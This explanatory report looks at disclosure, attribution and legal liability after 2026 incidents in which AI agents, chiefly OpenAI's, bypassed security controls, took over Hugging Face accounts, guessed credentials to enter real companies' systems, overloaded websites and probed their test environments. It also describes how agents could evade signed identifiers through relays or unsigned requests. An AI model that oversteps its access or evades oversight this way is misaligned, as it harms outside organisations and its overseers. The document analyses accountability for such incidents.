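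OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed someone's security controls without permission or affected the availability of a service. It also sends one when it isn't sure that the data a model obtained was meant to be public. A notice therefore doesn't prove that an agent broke into anything. Some notices concern what OpenAI calls "agent spam", such as messages on public wikis that the owners have to remove. OpenAI generally withholds the recipients' names but lets them identify themselves, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

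OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal after a delay of 83 days, at least 29 of which came after its security team had documented the incident. A five-day reporting deadline, counted from 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI knew, would have shortened the delay by 24 days, to 59. A reporting deadline can't help until the developer notices the incident, so a duty to monitor agents would have mattered more in this case.

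#### OpenAI's disclosure scheme

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can now flag a case, and investigators sort it into one of three tracks (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

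The scheme is an improvement because it covers behaviour that falls short of a security breach. OpenAI had kept quiet about the German wiki because the behaviour there was not a breach, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. But the slow track includes cases in which OpenAI may need to notify an outside party, so the people who need information most urgently have no promised date for receiving it. The scheme is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish.

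Singapore has asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane promises to alert those affected as soon as the company is confident that something has happened, but does not commit to a timeline. He points out some organisations want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. NIS2 already handles this by requiring a short warning first and a full report later, and developers could do the same.

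### Why attribution is hard

A website owner who has received no notice has to rely on the server's records, which usually contain an internet address, the time of each request and a label the visitor chose. The address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. If the agent came through a relay, such as a web archive or security scanner, the address identifies only the relay.

Outside researchers try to identify the agents responsible by comparing patterns of behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site from 13 May. Two other experts agreed, and one said the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". OpenAI had already disclosed part of this activity,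 which makes the attribution fairly strong.

Similar behaviour alone is weaker evidence, since agents from different companies may learn the same techniques. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that Transluce found unusual activity on several US government websites but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI.

#### What identifiers would change

An agent identifier is a label that connects an agent's requests to someone responsible for them. A plain-text label is easy to fake, so stronger identifiers use cryptography. The operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the website uses to check the signature. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, works this way.

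With signed requests, a library could limit one company's total traffic even if it were spread across 500 addresses, and could complain to the right company on the same day. The signature would not have to reveal who set the task, because the operator could keep that information private and release it if a court asked.

Identifiers would help much less with agents that are trying to get round a restriction. Such an agent might send unsigned requests or use a relay, and a library can't refuse all unsigned requests because that would block most human readers. The main benefit of identifiers would be to separate well-behaved agents from everyone else, leaving less traffic to investigate. AI companies could make identifiers more reliable by adding the signature in network software that the agent can't change or bypass.

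### A library and an unknown agent

Suppose a public library's online catalogue can handle 50 searches a second. One weekend, AI agents that the library cannot identify send 200 a second for ten hours, and the catalogue stops working. The library spends $3,000 on staff time and $2,500 on extra computing. Months later, it learns that the agents belonged to a market research firm, which had built them on a model from a large developer and asked them to find out which novels people borrow.

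To succeed in a negligence claim, the library would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. Failure to take reasonable care is getting easier to prove, because after the events of 2026 a firm can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen agents overloading a website. A simple cap on requests would have prevented the failure. But if other bots were straining the catalogue that weekend, the firm could dispute that it caused the loss. The Wikimedia Foundation would face the same problem in a claim over its outage in May.

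The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. American and English courts generally don't award compensation in negligence for financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage. American law has an older alternative called trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's belongings. In 2000 a federal court used it to order the company Bidder's Edge to stop its automated searches of eBay. California's supreme court later ruled, in a case about unwanted emails to Intel's staff, that the owner must show harm to the property or its use. A catalogue that stopped working should meet that test.

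The library's website may have terms of use that forbid automated searches. The library can enforce these terms as a contract only if the firm agreed to them, which is hard to show when an agent went straight to the search page and nobody clicked "accept". The firm's contract with the developer may well make the firm responsible for how it uses the model. That contract can determine which of the two companies finally bears the cost, but it doesn't bind the library.

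**Computer-misuse law.** The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It also allows some victims to sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, as the library did. But the catalogue is open to everyone, so a court might well find that ordinary searches were authorised, however many there were. The library would have a better case if the agents had used someone else's password or got past a block.

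#### The problem of intent

The law can't hold an agent responsible, so a prosecutor has to consider what the people behind it knew and intended. The researcher who asked about popular novels did not intend to crash anything. An operator whose agent breaks into a system can also claim not to have intended it. Blumenthal writes that the break-ins by OpenAI's agents "could be considered a federal crime", but a prosecutor would need to prove the state of mind that the offence requires.

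Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which California alleges that one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 27 June about agents searching for weaknesses in their test environment, and that OpenAI took this for part of the test and carried on. If the allegation is true, it is better evidence of carelessness than of intent. A company that ignored a second alert of the same kind would find it harder to defend itself by claiming that it had misunderstood.

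Civil cases often don't require proof of intent. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury or damaged private property, so the library would get nothing. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

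### California's lawsuit

The most important legal test so far avoids several of these obstacles because a state brought it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a claim more often made about things like pollution. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight.

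According to California, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that only 27 of these cases were public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The size of the penalties would depend on what counts as a violation:

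- One for each of 80 incidents: 80 × $2,500 × 2 named defendants = $400,000
- One for each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face: 17,600 × $2,500 × 2 = $88 million

The first sum is less than OpenAI spends in a day searching its records. Unless the court counts many separate violations, the orders to change OpenAI's practices would matter far more than the penalties. Neither would necessarily compensate the smaller sites that had to clean up after the agents.

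### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The best argument for holding the developer liable is that the developer can prevent the most harm. It trains the model, knows more than anyone about how the model misbehaves and could add a safeguard for every customer at once. In an essay summarised by The Indian Express, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies should be responsible for the harm their agents cause, even when unintended, both in internal tests and in released products. They expect liability for breaking basic safety rules to encourage companies to invest in control.

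The lawyer Petra Molnar adds in the same article that companies describe AI in whichever way suits them. She says they present a system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as a tool that a customer misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". Amazon blamed user error for its December 2025 outage, which resembles her second description, although Amazon was also the user.

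The deployer, however, chooses the task, the permissions and the number of agents. In the library example, only the market research firm knew it was about to send 7.2 million searches. A developer that had to pay for every customer's carelessness might restrict its models so heavily that they became much less useful. A developer may also have no control over a model that anyone can download and run.

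Shared liability seems fairest for the library, provided that it can claim the full amount from either company. The library can't tell whether the model, the instructions or the missing cap was most to blame, but the companies can, and they can divide the cost between themselves by contract. But a large developer can write those contracts in its own favour, so a small deployer might end up paying for the developer's mistakes. Courts or legislators could limit such terms.

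In many of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, since it made the models, set the tasks and ran the agents. Responsibility is harder to divide when a developer hires someone else to test its model. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced incidents to misconfigured tests involving the same outside company, Irregular. In Google's case, a Gemini model guessed credentials and got into the systems of three real companies. Those three companies would have a reasonable claim against Irregular for leaving the test connected to the internet, and perhaps another against Google, which chose the contractor and supplied the model.

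### What affected organisations want

Most of the affected organisations' public demands are about information and costs, not punishment. Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says the burden of protecting the public "is falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations". She wants non-profit website owners to be able to recognise agents and choose how to deal with them. Hugging Face asked for the agents' records and for computing power for cyber defence. California argues that the cost of containing agents should not fall on users or outside platforms.

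OpenAI has accepted some of the criticism. Lehane says it should have been "a lot faster" to notify Australia, and the company supports legal reporting standards. It also conceded, in a statement quoted in CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Infobae reports that OpenAI's response to Australia includes credits from a $1 billion fund and a working group due to make recommendations by the end of 2026. OpenAI decides who gets the credits, which are less useful than money to a library that needs to pay a technician.

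OpenAI is more defensive about the lawsuit. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California appears to be singling the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic support his claim that the problem is common, but they also make it harder for any developer to argue that the next incident was unforeseeable.
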